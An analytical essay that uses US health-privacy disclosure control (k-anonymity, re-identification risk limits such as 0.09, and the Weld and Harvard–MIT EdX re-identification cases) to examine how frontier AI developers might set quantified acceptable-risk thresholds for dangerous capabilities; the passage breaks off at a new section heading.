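# Quantified acceptable-risk thresholds: what disclosure control can teach about limits on dangerous AI capabilities

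## Two practices that must decide how much risk is acceptable

Disclosure control is a set of methods for publishing data about people while limiting what the data reveal about any one of them. Census bureaus, hospitals and health insurers use it when they give records to researchers or put them online. Useful data always carry some risk of exposing someone, so somebody has to decide how small that risk must be before the data are released. Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models face a similar decision. A model that helps chemists develop medicines may also help terrorists develop toxins, and before release the company has to decide how much help to terrorists it can accept. US health-privacy law has contained a test for deciding when data are safe enough to release for more than twenty years, and AI companies began to publish rules for their own decisions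 in 2023.

### Why removing names is not enough

A direct identifier, such as a name, address or telephone number, points to a person without any further information. Many organisations used to delete direct identifiers and treat the remaining data as anonymous. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that this fails because the remaining data often includes a quasi-identifier, which is a set of attributes (such as age, sex and postcode) that an outsider may know and use to find a person's record. Re-identification means attaching the correct identity to a record stripped of its direct identifiers.

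The small table below shows how it happens. Its four patients come from a teaching example in the *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The voters in the last column are fictitious.

| Age | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis | Registered voters with the same age, sex and ZIP code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
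| 15 | Male | 00000 | Diabetes | None |
| 21 | Female | 00001 | Influenza | Ana Reyes |
| 36 | Male | 10000 | Broken arm | John Hale, Peter Lund |
| 91 | Female | 10001 | Acid reflux | Ruth Baker |

Anyone who holds both lists can infer that Ana Reyes had influenza and Ruth Baker has acid reflux. The man with the broken arm has two possible names, so a guess between them is right half the time. The boy is too young to vote, so he stays unnamed. HHS describes three conditions for linking a record to a name: the record must stand out from others, another source must attach names to the same attributes, and someone must have a way to relate the two sources.

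All three conditions held in the United States in the 1990s. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, reported buying the voter list of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 people. Hospital records then in circulation also included ZIP code, birth date and sex. From 1990 census counts, she estimated that 87 per cent of the US population, 216 million people out of 248 million, were probably unique on five-digit ZIP code, sex and full date of birth. The HHS guidance cites estimates of "over 50%" for the same combination. The coarser combination of birth year, sex and first three ZIP digits is unique for only about 0.04 per cent of residents.

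In the most famous use of the Cambridge list, Sweeney, then a graduate student, found the hospital record of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, who had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996. The record was in data that a state insurance commission had released to researchers without names. Six people on the voter list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and only one of the three lived in his ZIP code.

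The match was less certain than it sounds. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, pointed out that the list covered only about 55 per cent of the people of Cambridge, so an unlisted man with the same birthday could have been the patient. The 2000 census counted 174 men aged 50 in Weld's ZIP code. If birthdays fall at random, the chance that none of the other 173 shared his is (364/365)^173, or about 62 per cent. That figure is probably too low, because the voter list had already ruled out the other registered men. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35 per cent of the city's adults were missing from the list; if the same share of these men were missing, the chance rises to roughly 85 per cent. Press reports of the date of Weld's admission, the tests and the diagnosis settled the matter. The probability that a re-identification is correct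 therefore depends heavily on what else the outsider can find out.

### The two routes in US health-privacy law

The Weld case influenced the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), which governs what healthcare providers, health plans and their contractors may do with patient records. The rule gives these organisations two ways to turn patient records into data they may share freely.

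One route, called Safe Harbor, requires the organisation to remove eighteen listed kinds of item, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs and any other unique identifying code. It may keep only the year of a date, and it must put everyone aged 90 or over into a single group. It may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area they cover has more than 20,000 people. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could still identify a person from what remains. In an example from HHS, a record gives the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, so deleting the listed items would not be enough. Safe Harbor is simple to apply and check, but it removes useful detail. A researcher studying how infections spread through a ward from day to day can do little with only the year of admission.

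The alternative is expert determination, in which a qualified person analyses the particular dataset and finds that the risk of identification is low enough. The expert may keep a date or a more precise location if the analysis supports it. The legal test for that finding is one sentence long, and each clause sets a separate requirement.

The expert must determine that "the risk is very small". HHS attaches no number to these words because a risk calculated for a dataset in one setting may be wrong for the same data in another. The expert therefore has to define "very small" case by case, and practitioners have had to set their own numerical limits. HHS also states that the risk remaining in data from either route is "not zero". The standard is thus a judgment about how much risk is tolerable, and HHS never meant it as a guarantee.

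The risk is that someone could use the data to identify a patient "alone or in combination with other reasonably available information". The expert therefore has to consider what voter lists, other public registers and commercial databases contain, and how much they cost to get. In the guidance's example, voter lists were free in North Carolina and cost over $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might judge the same medical data riskier in North Carolina.

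The person who might make the identification is "an anticipated recipient", so the expert need not assume the most skilled attacker but must consider who will hold the data and what they know. The same dataset can therefore be acceptable for one recipient but not another, and an expert may prepare different versions for different recipients so long as nobody can combine them to undo the protection. The expert may also give some weight to a contract that forbids attempts at re-identification, although HHS does not accept it as a substitute for the analysis.

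Finally, the expert must document "the methods and results of the analysis that justify such determination". HHS does not require the expert to use a particular method or hold a particular degree, but its Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the rule, can ask to see the documents.

Once data have met either standard, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts their use or disclosure. The law therefore concentrates its control before release, as any rule must when what is released is easy to copy and hard to call back.

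### The same decision for an AI model

In frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), a dangerous capability is an ability that someone could use to cause serious harm. Two examples that recur in company documents are guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and finding and exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended software. Such abilities can rarely be separated from useful ones, since the same skill lets someone exploit a software flaw or find it so that it can be repaired.

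The decision depends on how much the model adds. Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to carry out a harmful task when using an AI model, compared with a stated baseline without it. The choice of baseline can change the answer. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help relative to the tools available in 2021, before today's chatbots existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines a related notion, marginal risk, as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. A new model only slightly better than its rivals could provide large uplift over the tools of 2021 but pose almost no marginal risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) documents developers' disagreement about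 which comparison to make.

A safeguard is a measure meant to stop a system from causing harm. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who may use a model, and encryption of its weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published rules on which capabilities it tests for and what it does when they appear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is one. OpenAI has two. It wrote the governance framework just mentioned to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, and its older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach.

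### Four kinds of threshold

Frameworks and laws set many thresholds, and the word has at least four different meanings. Companies also confuse these meanings in their own documents. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for limits it had defined by what a model can do.

The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of computing power. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations) is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer takes on extra duties. Regulators like this measure because a developer can calculate it before there is a finished model to test. But it is a poor guide to danger. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways to reach frontier abilities while staying under such a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing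 models, expanding a model, and using more computation when the model answers questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also observes that computation at the time of use has become more important relative to the initial training run. Koessler and colleagues would keep the measure as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability, usually described in words, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for those that could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber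 capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and monitored every use of the model as an autonomous agent. The announcement contained no estimate of the probability that anyone would come to harm, and a capability threshold does not require one.

A pass mark is the score on one test that a developer treats as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI calls these scores "indicative thresholds" in a passage that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. The name "pass mark" can mislead, because a high score is a warning sign. Pass marks are often exact numbers, but they measure only performance on the test. A model might correctly answer nine in ten questions about laboratory faults and still be of little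 use to a novice at a bench. In its governance framework, OpenAI therefore does not treat a pass as enough to establish that a model has crossed the capability threshold, and looks to further evidence such as expert attempts to misuse the model. It also treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on the model's capability, because better tools and prompting may later draw out more.

A risk threshold is a limit stated directly as the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have used such thresholds for decades. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues sketch a possible AI version,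 in which the likelihood that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

Some figures in AI documents look like risk thresholds but specify only the severity of a harm. For example, OpenAI's governance framework defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The definition sets no limit on how likely such an incident may be, so it is not enough by itself to decide whether a release is acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's Preparedness Framework a score of 0% on whether it expressed risk tolerance quantitatively in terms of both severity and likelihood.

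The gap exists because each step from computing power through capability to risk comes closer to what people care about but is harder to measure. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that aviation regulators can draw on empirical data and well-understood failures, whereas AI developers lack a comparable history. Koessler and colleagues accept this point and recommend that companies state how much risk is too much, use that figure to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then act mainly on those thresholds. A developer that skips the first step can show that its model stays below a threshold, but not that the threshold is in the right place. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies had set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification,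 and that outsiders often could not verify whether a model had crossed one.

### The question

A developer might be able to set a numerical limit on uplift, as an expert in disclosure control does for re-identification risk, because the clauses of the HIPAA test seem to carry over. The anticipated recipient becomes the person who might misuse the model under a given form of release. Reasonably available information becomes the manuals, materials and rival models that person can already get. "Very small" becomes a limit on the added danger, and the documented finding becomes a sign-off, in which a named person or body records the judgment that the release meets the standard.

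This analogy has to be tested before anyone relies on it. The harms are very different. A failure of disclosure control exposes people who are in the data, often one at a time, and census counts help the expert estimate how likely that is. A failure in frontier AI could kill large numbers of people who never used the model. The quantities being measured also differ. Re-identification is the event that the privacy test is meant to make unlikely, while uplift only changes what somebody could do. Whether anyone dies also depends on how many people want to cause such harm, whether they can get the materials, and how well society is prepared.

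## How disclosure control turns "very small" into a number

Experts in health data put a number on "very small" by calculating the probability that someone could attach the right name to a record and comparing the result with a limit. The calculation is mostly counting, and another expert with the same data and assumptions can repeat it, but the limit has a much weaker basis.

Khaled El Emam and Bradley Malin describe both moves in *Concepts and Methods for De-identifying Clinical Trial Data* (2015), an appendix to an Institute of Medicine report on how drug companies and universities might share clinical trial participants' records. They intend the method for clinical, administrative and survey data, but not for genomes, which have too many distinguishing features for it to work well.

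### Choosing what an outsider might know

The expert begins by deleting direct identifiers or replacing them with codes. El Emam and Malin assign a re-identification risk of 1 to any direct identifier left in the data. This overstates the risk from a common surname like Smith, but the assumption is cautious, and researchers lose little from it because they rarely analyse patients' names.

Quasi-identifiers take more thought, because an attribute must meet three conditions to count as one. It must be stable enough for two sources to agree on it, which rules out a blood glucose reading. It must vary within the dataset, so a breast cancer diagnosis doesn't qualify in a breast cancer trial, although it may in an insurer's general claims file. An outsider must also be able to learn it together with a name, which is unlikely for the exact time an implanted medical device fired, even if that time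 is unique to one patient.

This last condition, which El Emam and Malin call knowability, depends heavily on who the outsider is. A neighbour or colleague may know a patient's date of birth, ethnicity, number of children and rough income. A stranger has to infer such facts, find them in a register or buy them from a data broker. El Emam and Malin would disregard facts that only a few unusually open people reveal about themselves online. They suggest that two analysts classify the attributes separately and measure their agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that equals 1 when agreement is perfect. If kappa is above 0.8, the two analysts settle their remaining differences in a meeting, and if it is lower, a larger group decides.

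The two analysts can agree and still be wrong, because both may overlook the same register. The mistake then affects every later step. For example, a calculation based on five quasi-identifiers does not account for someone who also knows a sixth.

### Counting look-alikes

An equivalence class is the set of records that share the same values on every quasi-identifier. If a class contains k records, each has a re-identification risk of 1/k. In El Emam and Malin's example dataset, five of the patients are men born in 1967, so each has a risk of 1/5, or 0.2. If the expert groups birth years into five-year bands, eight men fall into the band from 1965 to 1969 and the risk drops to 1/8, or 0.125. A dataset has k-anonymity when every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k-1 others.

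The four patients in the HHS teaching example were all unique on age, sex and ZIP code, so each began with a risk of 1. HHS makes the table 2-anonymous by reducing age to "under 30" or "over 30", deleting sex and removing the last digit of the ZIP code. The boy with diabetes then looks the same as the woman with influenza, and the man with the broken arm looks the same as the 91-year-old, so each record has a risk of 0.5. HHS offers this only as an illustration, and El Emam and Malin advise against releasing records at that level.

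The 1/k figure assumes that the attacker knows every quasi-identifier exactly, finds the right class, and guesses among its records with no reason to prefer one. Real attackers often do worse. HHS pointed out when it issued the Privacy Rule in 2000 that the target may be missing from one of the two files, or that the files may record the same attribute differently. But an attacker who knows one more fact than the expert assumed will do better than 1/k, so the measure is cautious only if the list of quasi-identifiers is complete.

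### One figure for the whole dataset

An organisation releases a whole dataset, so the expert needs a way to combine the risks of the individual records. In an invented trial of 24 patients, for example, an outsider could know only each patient's sex and decade of birth.

| Sex and decade of birth | Records | Risk for each record |
|---|---|---|
| Men, 1950s | 8 | 0.125 |
| Men, 1960s | 3 | 0.33 |
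| Men, 1970s | 1 | 1 |
| Women, 1950s | 6 | 0.17 |
| Women, 1960s | 4 | 0.25 |
| Women, 1970s | 2 | 0.5 |

Maximum risk is the highest risk of any record. Here it is 1, because one record belongs to the only man born in the 1970s. El Emam and Malin recommend this measure for public releases, reasoning that someone who wants to embarrass the publisher will target the record that is easiest to identify.

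Average risk is the mean risk across all records. Each class adds 1 to the total (eight records at one-eighth, three at one-third), so the average is the number of classes divided by the number of records. In this trial it is 6/24, or 0.25. El Emam and Malin prefer the average for restricted releases, where a contract forbids re-identification and an attacker, if there is one, might be looking for any of the patients.

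The average risk can be acceptable even when one patient is completely exposed. El Emam and Malin therefore propose a "strict average". The expert first checks that no record has a risk above 0.33, which rules out classes of one or two, and then calculates the average. The 24 patients fail the check. If the expert deletes the man and the two women born in the 1970s, 21 records remain in four classes. The maximum risk is then 0.33 and the average is 4/21, or 0.19.

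The choice of measure can determine whether a release passes. In El Emam and Malin's example dataset, replacing year of birth with decade of birth lowers the average risk from 0.59 to 0.33, but the maximum risk stays at 1 because one record is still unique.

Even the strict average allows very unequal protection. Imagine 1,000 patient records, of which thirty fall into ten classes of three and the rest into eighty classes of about twelve. The average risk is 90 classes divided by 1,000 records, or 0.09, but thirty patients each have a risk of one in three. European regulators may not accept that. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, a dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every person in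 it. Some people may be better protected than others, but everyone must meet the standard, and an average cannot show that they do. The rule is not yet final; according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, the consultation ran until 30 October 2026.

### When outsiders do not know who took part

So far we have assumed that the attacker knows the target is in the data. Often nobody outside the trial knows this, and the uncertainty lowers the risk.

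HHS gives the example of a dataset with one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. Someone who picks his record and looks for its owner finds five candidates, so the risk is 0.2 rather than 1. The risk is the same for someone who starts with a person and looks for his record. If each of the five men was equally likely to be in the dataset, a given man has a one in five chance of being there, and if he is, the record must be his. More generally, if F people in the population share a set of quasi-identifiers and the dataset contains f of them, the chance that a particular person is included is f/F and the chance of then choosing his record is 1/f. The product is 1/F, so the size of the class in the population now determines the risk.

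Experts rarely have a list of the population, so they must estimate F. A record that is unique in the dataset might belong to a common kind of person who was sampled only once, or to someone who is unique in the population. The expert in the HHS example does not know about the other four men, so he or she assumes that the record is unique in the population and recommends deleting it, which protects the patient but loses some data. El Emam and Malin would use statistical estimators instead, and they point to a large literature on them. They argue that even a trial of treatments for a rare disease may have an acceptable risk if the sample is small enough.

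The benefit disappears if outsiders can find out who took part. El Emam and Malin call such a dataset "closed". One example is a study of teenage drug use that needs parental consent, because every parent then knows whether their child is in it. Another is a trial that enrols everyone who attends a particular clinic. Participants may also announce on social media that they took part. In these cases the expert has to use the smaller classes in the dataset itself.

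The choice of population can change the measured risk more than anything the expert does to the data. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) evaluates medicines for the EU and publishes clinical reports that companies have anonymised and submitted. The EMA's *Anonymisation Report Form Instructions* (2024), which cover a form shared with the Canadian regulator, Health Canada, require a company to state its reference population. The company may count only the patients in the trial, those in similar trials by the same sponsor, those in all similar trials, or every such patient in a geographic area. Suppose a man shares his quasi-identifiers with two others in his trial and with 39 others across all similar trials. For the same report, his risk is 0.33 if the company counts only the trial and 0.025 if it counts all similar trials.

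### Three ways that restricted data can expose someone

For a public release, El Emam and Malin assume that somebody will attack, so they use the maximum risk as it stands. When data go only to an approved researcher, an attack may never happen. They therefore multiply the chance of success by the chance of the event that would make it possible. They consider three such events:

- **A deliberate attempt by the recipient or a rogue employee:** Pr(attempt) × Pr(re-identification | attempt)
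- **An analyst recognising someone by accident:** Pr(acquaintance) × Pr(re-identification | acquaintance)
- **A data breach at the recipient's institution:** Pr(breach) × Pr(re-identification | breach)

The vertical bar means "given that". The expert measures the right-hand probability from the class sizes in the data, as before, but has to get the left-hand one from elsewhere. The overall risk is the largest of the three products.

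Breaches are the easiest to quantify because industry surveys count them. El Emam and Malin cite surveys in which 19 per cent of healthcare organisations in 2010 and 27 per cent in 2012 reported a breach in the previous year. If the records are in classes of five, the re-identification risk is 0.27 × 1/5 = 0.054 using the 2012 figure and 0.038 using the 2010 figure. With a limit of 0.05, a dataset that passed using the 2010 figure would therefore fail using the 2012 one.

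These surveys cover a single year, but a research team may keep data for much longer, and the formula has no term for how long the data are kept. If the chance of a breach is 27 per cent every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one breach in five years is 1 - 0.73^5, or 79 per cent, and the risk rises from 0.054 to 0.16. The calculation is cautious in other respects, because the surveys include breaches that may not have touched the trial data, and because it assumes that whoever obtained the records would try to name the patients.

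For accidental recognition in a breast cancer trial, Pr(acquaintance) is the chance that the analyst knows someone with breast cancer. If the analyst knows 150 people and one person in a hundred has the disease, that chance is 1 - 0.99^150, or 78 per cent. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, it is about 1.5 per cent. Rare diseases produce smaller classes, but the analyst is also less likely to know a patient.

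Pr(attempt) is the most subjective input. El Emam and Malin base it on the recipient's security and privacy controls and on the contract, so it is a judgment about how particular people will behave.

Taking only the largest product also understates the total risk. Suppose the three risks are 0.054, 0.05 and 0.04, all below 0.09. If they are independent, the chance of at least one re-identification is 1 - (0.946 × 0.95 × 0.96), or about 0.14.

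### Where the limits come from

Statistical agencies refused to publish small counts in tables long before anyone applied the same rule to individual records. A count, such as the number of men aged 30 to 35 in a district, had to reach a minimum to be published. Experts in disclosure control converted these minimum cell sizes into probabilities by dividing one by the minimum. El Emam and Malin collected the precedents.

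| Smallest group allowed | Limit on risk | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | Some public health offices; a recommendation for US HIV/AIDS data |
| 5 | 0.2 | The most common minimum; a recommendation for Canadian abortion data |
| 11 | 0.09 | Some US releases, including data from the federal Medicare agency |
| 20 | 0.05 | Some Canadian releases |

The largest minimum they found was 25, equivalent to 0.04. They regard data with groups smaller than three as identifiable. They would reserve groups of three for trusted recipients bound by an agreement, and they recommend groups of 20 for data anyone may download without conditions.

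US regulators have declined to choose from this list. HHS sets no figure for "very small" and no universal value of k, and it tells the expert to fit k to the anticipated recipient. The rule also sets no expiry date for a determination, although some experts add one because computing power and outside data sources change. Two competent experts could therefore apply different limits to the same dataset and both satisfy the rule.

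El Emam and Malin quote a 2008 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which defines anonymisation as breaking the link between identifying data and the person they describe. Taken literally, that definition allows no remaining risk. El Emam and Malin read it to mean making the probability very small, so they still need to get a limit from another source.

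The EMA and Health Canada encourage companies to set a risk limit of 0.09 before publishing a clinical report, but this limit is not legally binding. On the form, the company enters the risk before anonymisation, the target, and the risk that remains afterwards, which the EMA expects to be no higher than the target. A company may still rate the risk in words such as "low" or "medium", but it has to justify doing so.

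The working figure is still 0.09. The EMA's *External guidance on the implementation of the European Medicines Agency policy* (2017) did not mandate a specific method. Version 1.5, which followed in May 2025, makes the report form mandatory and confirms risk assessment as the preferred approach, according to the EMA's *Summary of changes to the 'External guidance'* (2025). The EMA's *Clinical Data Publication (CDP)* (2025), a set of questions and answers from July of that year, refers companies to the instructions that contain the 0.09 figure. It also says that the agency reviews each company's report but does not formally endorse the level of anonymisation.

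A group of eleven has a risk of 1/11, or 0.0909, which is slightly more than the 0.09 limit, so a company that reads the limit strictly needs groups of at least twelve, with a risk of 0.083. Most likely 0.09 is 1/11 rounded to two decimal places, and whoever set it meant groups of eleven to pass. El Emam and Malin round the same way when they accept classes of three under a limit of 0.33.

To publish all 24 records from the invented trial with a maximum risk of 0.09, calculated from the trial's patients alone, the expert would have to delete decade of birth. That leaves twelve men and twelve women, each with a risk of 0.083. Researchers could then learn nothing from the data about how the treatment works at different ages. If one man had dropped out, the remaining eleven would each have a risk of 0.091, which is over the limit on a strict reading.

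The regulators' figure is also looser than the one El Emam and Malin recommend for open data. The EMA describes its audience as the broadest possible spectrum, from doctors to journalists and curious members of the public, which seems to call for groups of 20. The looser figure is partly explained by the requirement, at least under the EMA's 2017 guidance, that users register and accept terms that forbid re-identification. Yet the same guidance treats publication as a public release, for which it says no controls can be put in place.

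### What moves the limit

El Emam and Malin want the expert to choose a limit within the range of precedents by considering the recipient's security and privacy practices, how seriously a disclosure would invade the patients' privacy, and whether the recipient has the motive, skill and money to re-identify anyone. The seriousness of the invasion depends on how sensitive the data are, what injury a disclosure could cause, and how far the patients consented to the sharing. Psychiatric records going to a company that could profit from knowing the patients' names would get a limit near the bottom of the range, while a routine dataset going to a hospital with audited systems and a strict contract could have one near the top.

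This is sensible, but it can count the same safeguards twice. Good controls at the recipient's institution raise the limit and also reduce Pr(attempt), which lowers the risk that the expert compares with the limit. Suppose strong controls raise the limit from 0.05 to 0.2 and cut Pr(attempt) from 1 to 0.3. For deliberate attacks, the highest acceptable chance of success given an attempt then rises about thirteenfold, from 0.05 to 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. The strict average's ceiling of 0.33 for any single record would stop an expert from allowing the full increase.

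The EDPB is more sceptical about two of these factors. It cautions against relying on "lack of motivation", because motives are hard to demonstrate and may change, and because people also identify others by accident or negligence. The expert may still weigh what re-identified data would be worth to someone against the cost of obtaining them. The EDPB also says that contracts should only complement technical measures, since the parties may revise or ignore them. It recommends safety margins because outsiders' abilities change over time, for example after a data leak, and it expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of re-identification. If the final guidelines keep these passages, an expert in Europe will find it harder to justify a limit of 0.2 or 0.33 by pointing to a signed agreement and a recipient with no obvious motive.

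People who want to use the data also put pressure on the limit. In El Emam and Malin's procedure, an expert who cannot get useful data under the limit may change the assumptions, ask the users to accept less detail, or modify the limit. Under the HHS guidance, however, the usefulness of the data does not determine whether they meet the standard. An expert who raises the limit because the data came out too blurred has let usefulness decide, and the written record of the analysis should at least show this.

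### Whether precedent is a good enough reason

These numbers come from an agency's decision, at some point, not to publish counts below five. Other agencies did the same, and experts later converted the practice into a probability. None of the numbers was calculated from how much harm patients should have to tolerate.

El Emam and Malin defend the reliance on precedent by arguing that custodians in several countries have used these limits for decades. They also cite El Emam and colleagues' 2011 systematic review of publicly known attacks, in which attackers had high success rates only where the publisher had not de-identified the data at all or had not followed good practice. El Emam and Malin conclude that current standards give "reasonably strong protections".

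The argument has some force. An organisation that wants to release a particular dataset will find it harder to loosen a limit that many others share, and decades of releases without a known disaster are some evidence for the standards. But the review supports the standards as a package, so it cannot show that 0.09 is right and 0.2 is too high. It also covers only attacks that somebody made public, and a person who re-identifies patients to blackmail them has no reason to publish the result. The claim of international consistency is hard to reconcile with El Emam and Malin's own survey, in which minimums range from 3 to 25, and with their remark that there is no agreed limit even for highly sensitive data. If the limits tracked harm, the recommended minimums for HIV and abortion data would probably not be as low as three and five.

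The regulators have had doubts too. The EMA's slide presentation *Analysis of clinical reports published in the context of Policy 0070* lists "limited confidence with the assumptions" among its conclusions and names the threshold as one of those assumptions. In March 2025, the agency was still asking the EDPB to clarify the conditions for anonymity, in a response to a consultation on a related topic (EMA, 2025). Some direct evidence about the threshold comes from a commissioned attack on a clinical report anonymised to 0.09.

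Precedent would also be the hardest part of the method for an AI developer to borrow. The 1/k calculation has an analogue in any field where things can be counted, but there is no stock of past releases showing how much uplift people have been willing to accept.

The limit also doesn't depend on the size of the dataset. Suppose an attacker knows the names of all twelve people in a class and assigns them to the twelve records at random. On average one name will be right, whatever the size of the class. A dataset of 12,000 records in classes of twelve would therefore give the attacker about 1,000 correct matches, and one of 1.2 million records about 100,000. Both datasets pass, because each has a risk of 0.083 per record. The attacker could not tell which matches were correct, which greatly reduces their value. The EDPB does not count a similar case as identification, in which someone infers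 the salaries of a whole workforce but is right with confidence about only one employee and cannot tell which. But anyone setting a limit on total harm would want to know whether thousands or hundreds of thousands of people were exposed.

The figure of 0.09 is the chance that an attack on one record succeeds, given that someone makes the attack and knows the quasi-identifiers. It is not the chance that a patient will be identified in the coming year. It is far higher than the British nuclear limit of one death in ten thousand per year, but that limit is an annual risk, and comparing the two would require knowing how often people attack datasets of this kind. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that someone would attack a particular patient's record in a class of twelve, that patient's annual risk would be 0.01 × 0.083, or about one in 1,200. For public data, El Emam and Malin do not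 estimate the chance of an attack but assume that one will happen. This is prudent, but it means that a dataset nobody will ever attack can carry the same 0.09 as one that attracts a determined attacker every month.

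## Data releases that met the standard and were then attacked

The calculated risk of a release depends on what the expert assumes outsiders can find out. One way to test that assumption is to attack the published data. Researchers have done this many times, but seldom to data that specialists had prepared to a recognised standard, so defenders of disclosure control could usually reply that the publisher had not done the job properly. That reply is harder to make about a set of student records from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

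### The Harvard and MIT student records

In 2014 the two universities published the records of 476,532 people who had registered for courses on EdX, their online learning platform. Each record gave the student's gender, year of birth, country and level of education. For each of sixteen courses, it also showed whether the student had enrolled, whether they had earned a certificate, their final grade, and how many messages they had posted in the course forum.

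The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the US law on student records, prohibits publishing data that would let anyone identify a student with reasonable certainty. Guidance from the Department of Education describes groups of three as the absolute minimum and mentions five or ten as stricter choices. The EdX team chose k-anonymity with k = 5, so no record was meant to have a re-identification risk above 0.2. Harvard professors of computer science and statistics oversaw the work, and the universities' lawyers guided it.

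Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, found that the team had protected the attributes in the published file in separate groups. It had made sure that at least five students shared every combination of courses and that, within each course, at least five shared every combination of gender, year of birth, country and number of forum posts. But it never checked the combination of courses together with the other attributes. Suppose five students took the same three courses, and five Italian women born in 1986 took one of those courses and never posted in its forum. Both groups pass the test, but if only one student belongs to both, anyone who knows all these facts can pick out her record. On the combined attributes, 33,925 students (7.1 per cent) were unique and 73,136 were in groups smaller than five. The team had never claimed to protect the combination, although it had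 accepted that each attribute in it might be public.

The team also undid some of its own protection. It first grouped students by their combination of courses and then deleted rows to fix the other groups. If a group of five loses three members, the remaining two are exposed. In the published file, 245 students had a unique combination of courses and 753 were in groups smaller than five, although the team believed it had made the course combinations 5-anonymous. Recounting the groups in the finished file would have revealed the mistake.

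The team also underestimated what outsiders could know. It left certificates and level of education out of every quasi-identifier, although people routinely list both on LinkedIn. EdX and LinkedIn were even working together at the time so that students could display their certificates there.

These counts overstate the danger in one respect. Many students had left their gender, birth year or education blank, so a record that looks unique may match an incomplete one. When Cohen treated every blank as a possible match, the number of unique students fell from 33,925 to 9,125. The difference comes from what students chose not to tell EdX rather than from the team's efforts to anonymize the data.

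Cohen tested whether the records could be linked to names by playing an employer who has read an applicant's CV and wants to know which courses the applicant failed. This is a better legal test than an attack by a friend, because FERPA does not protect against people with "personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances". Of the 16,224 students with at least one certificate, 732 had a unique combination of facts that a CV would show, even allowing for blanks, and 333 of those had failed to complete a course. Cohen picked 135 who were especially easy to distinguish, paid $119.95 for a month's access to LinkedIn's recruiting tools, and searched by hand. Three matched a LinkedIn profile.

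Cohen is 90 to 95 per cent confident in the matches. Nobody confirmed them, because the university's ethics board had told Cohen not to contact the students. Most of the doubt comes from having to infer age and location from a career history. Cohen also estimates a chance of very roughly 0.1 to 1 per cent that the true match was among the 121,160 students whom the team had deleted from the file.

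The three students Cohen named were 2.2 per cent of the 135 selected because they were exposed, and about one in 159,000 of the 476,532 in the file, most of whom Cohen never searched for. Neither rate estimates how many students a determined attacker could have named. After Cohen reported the problem, Harvard and MIT replaced the file with a heavily redacted one.

The release resembles a HIPAA expert determination in that qualified people did the work, documented it, and used a method that specialists generally accept, which the Institute of Medicine appendix by El Emam and Malin lists among the requirements. The main difference, according to Cohen, is that they concluded the probability of re-identification was "low", whereas HIPAA requires "very small". HIPAA would also have required the experts to consider reasonably available information, which surely included certificates on LinkedIn,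 and El Emam and Malin recommend groups of 20 for data that anyone may download. The EdX file therefore shows that specialists working under a privacy law can misjudge the risk of re-identification, but it is weaker evidence about releases that follow the HIPAA procedure closely.

### Hospital records and newspaper stories

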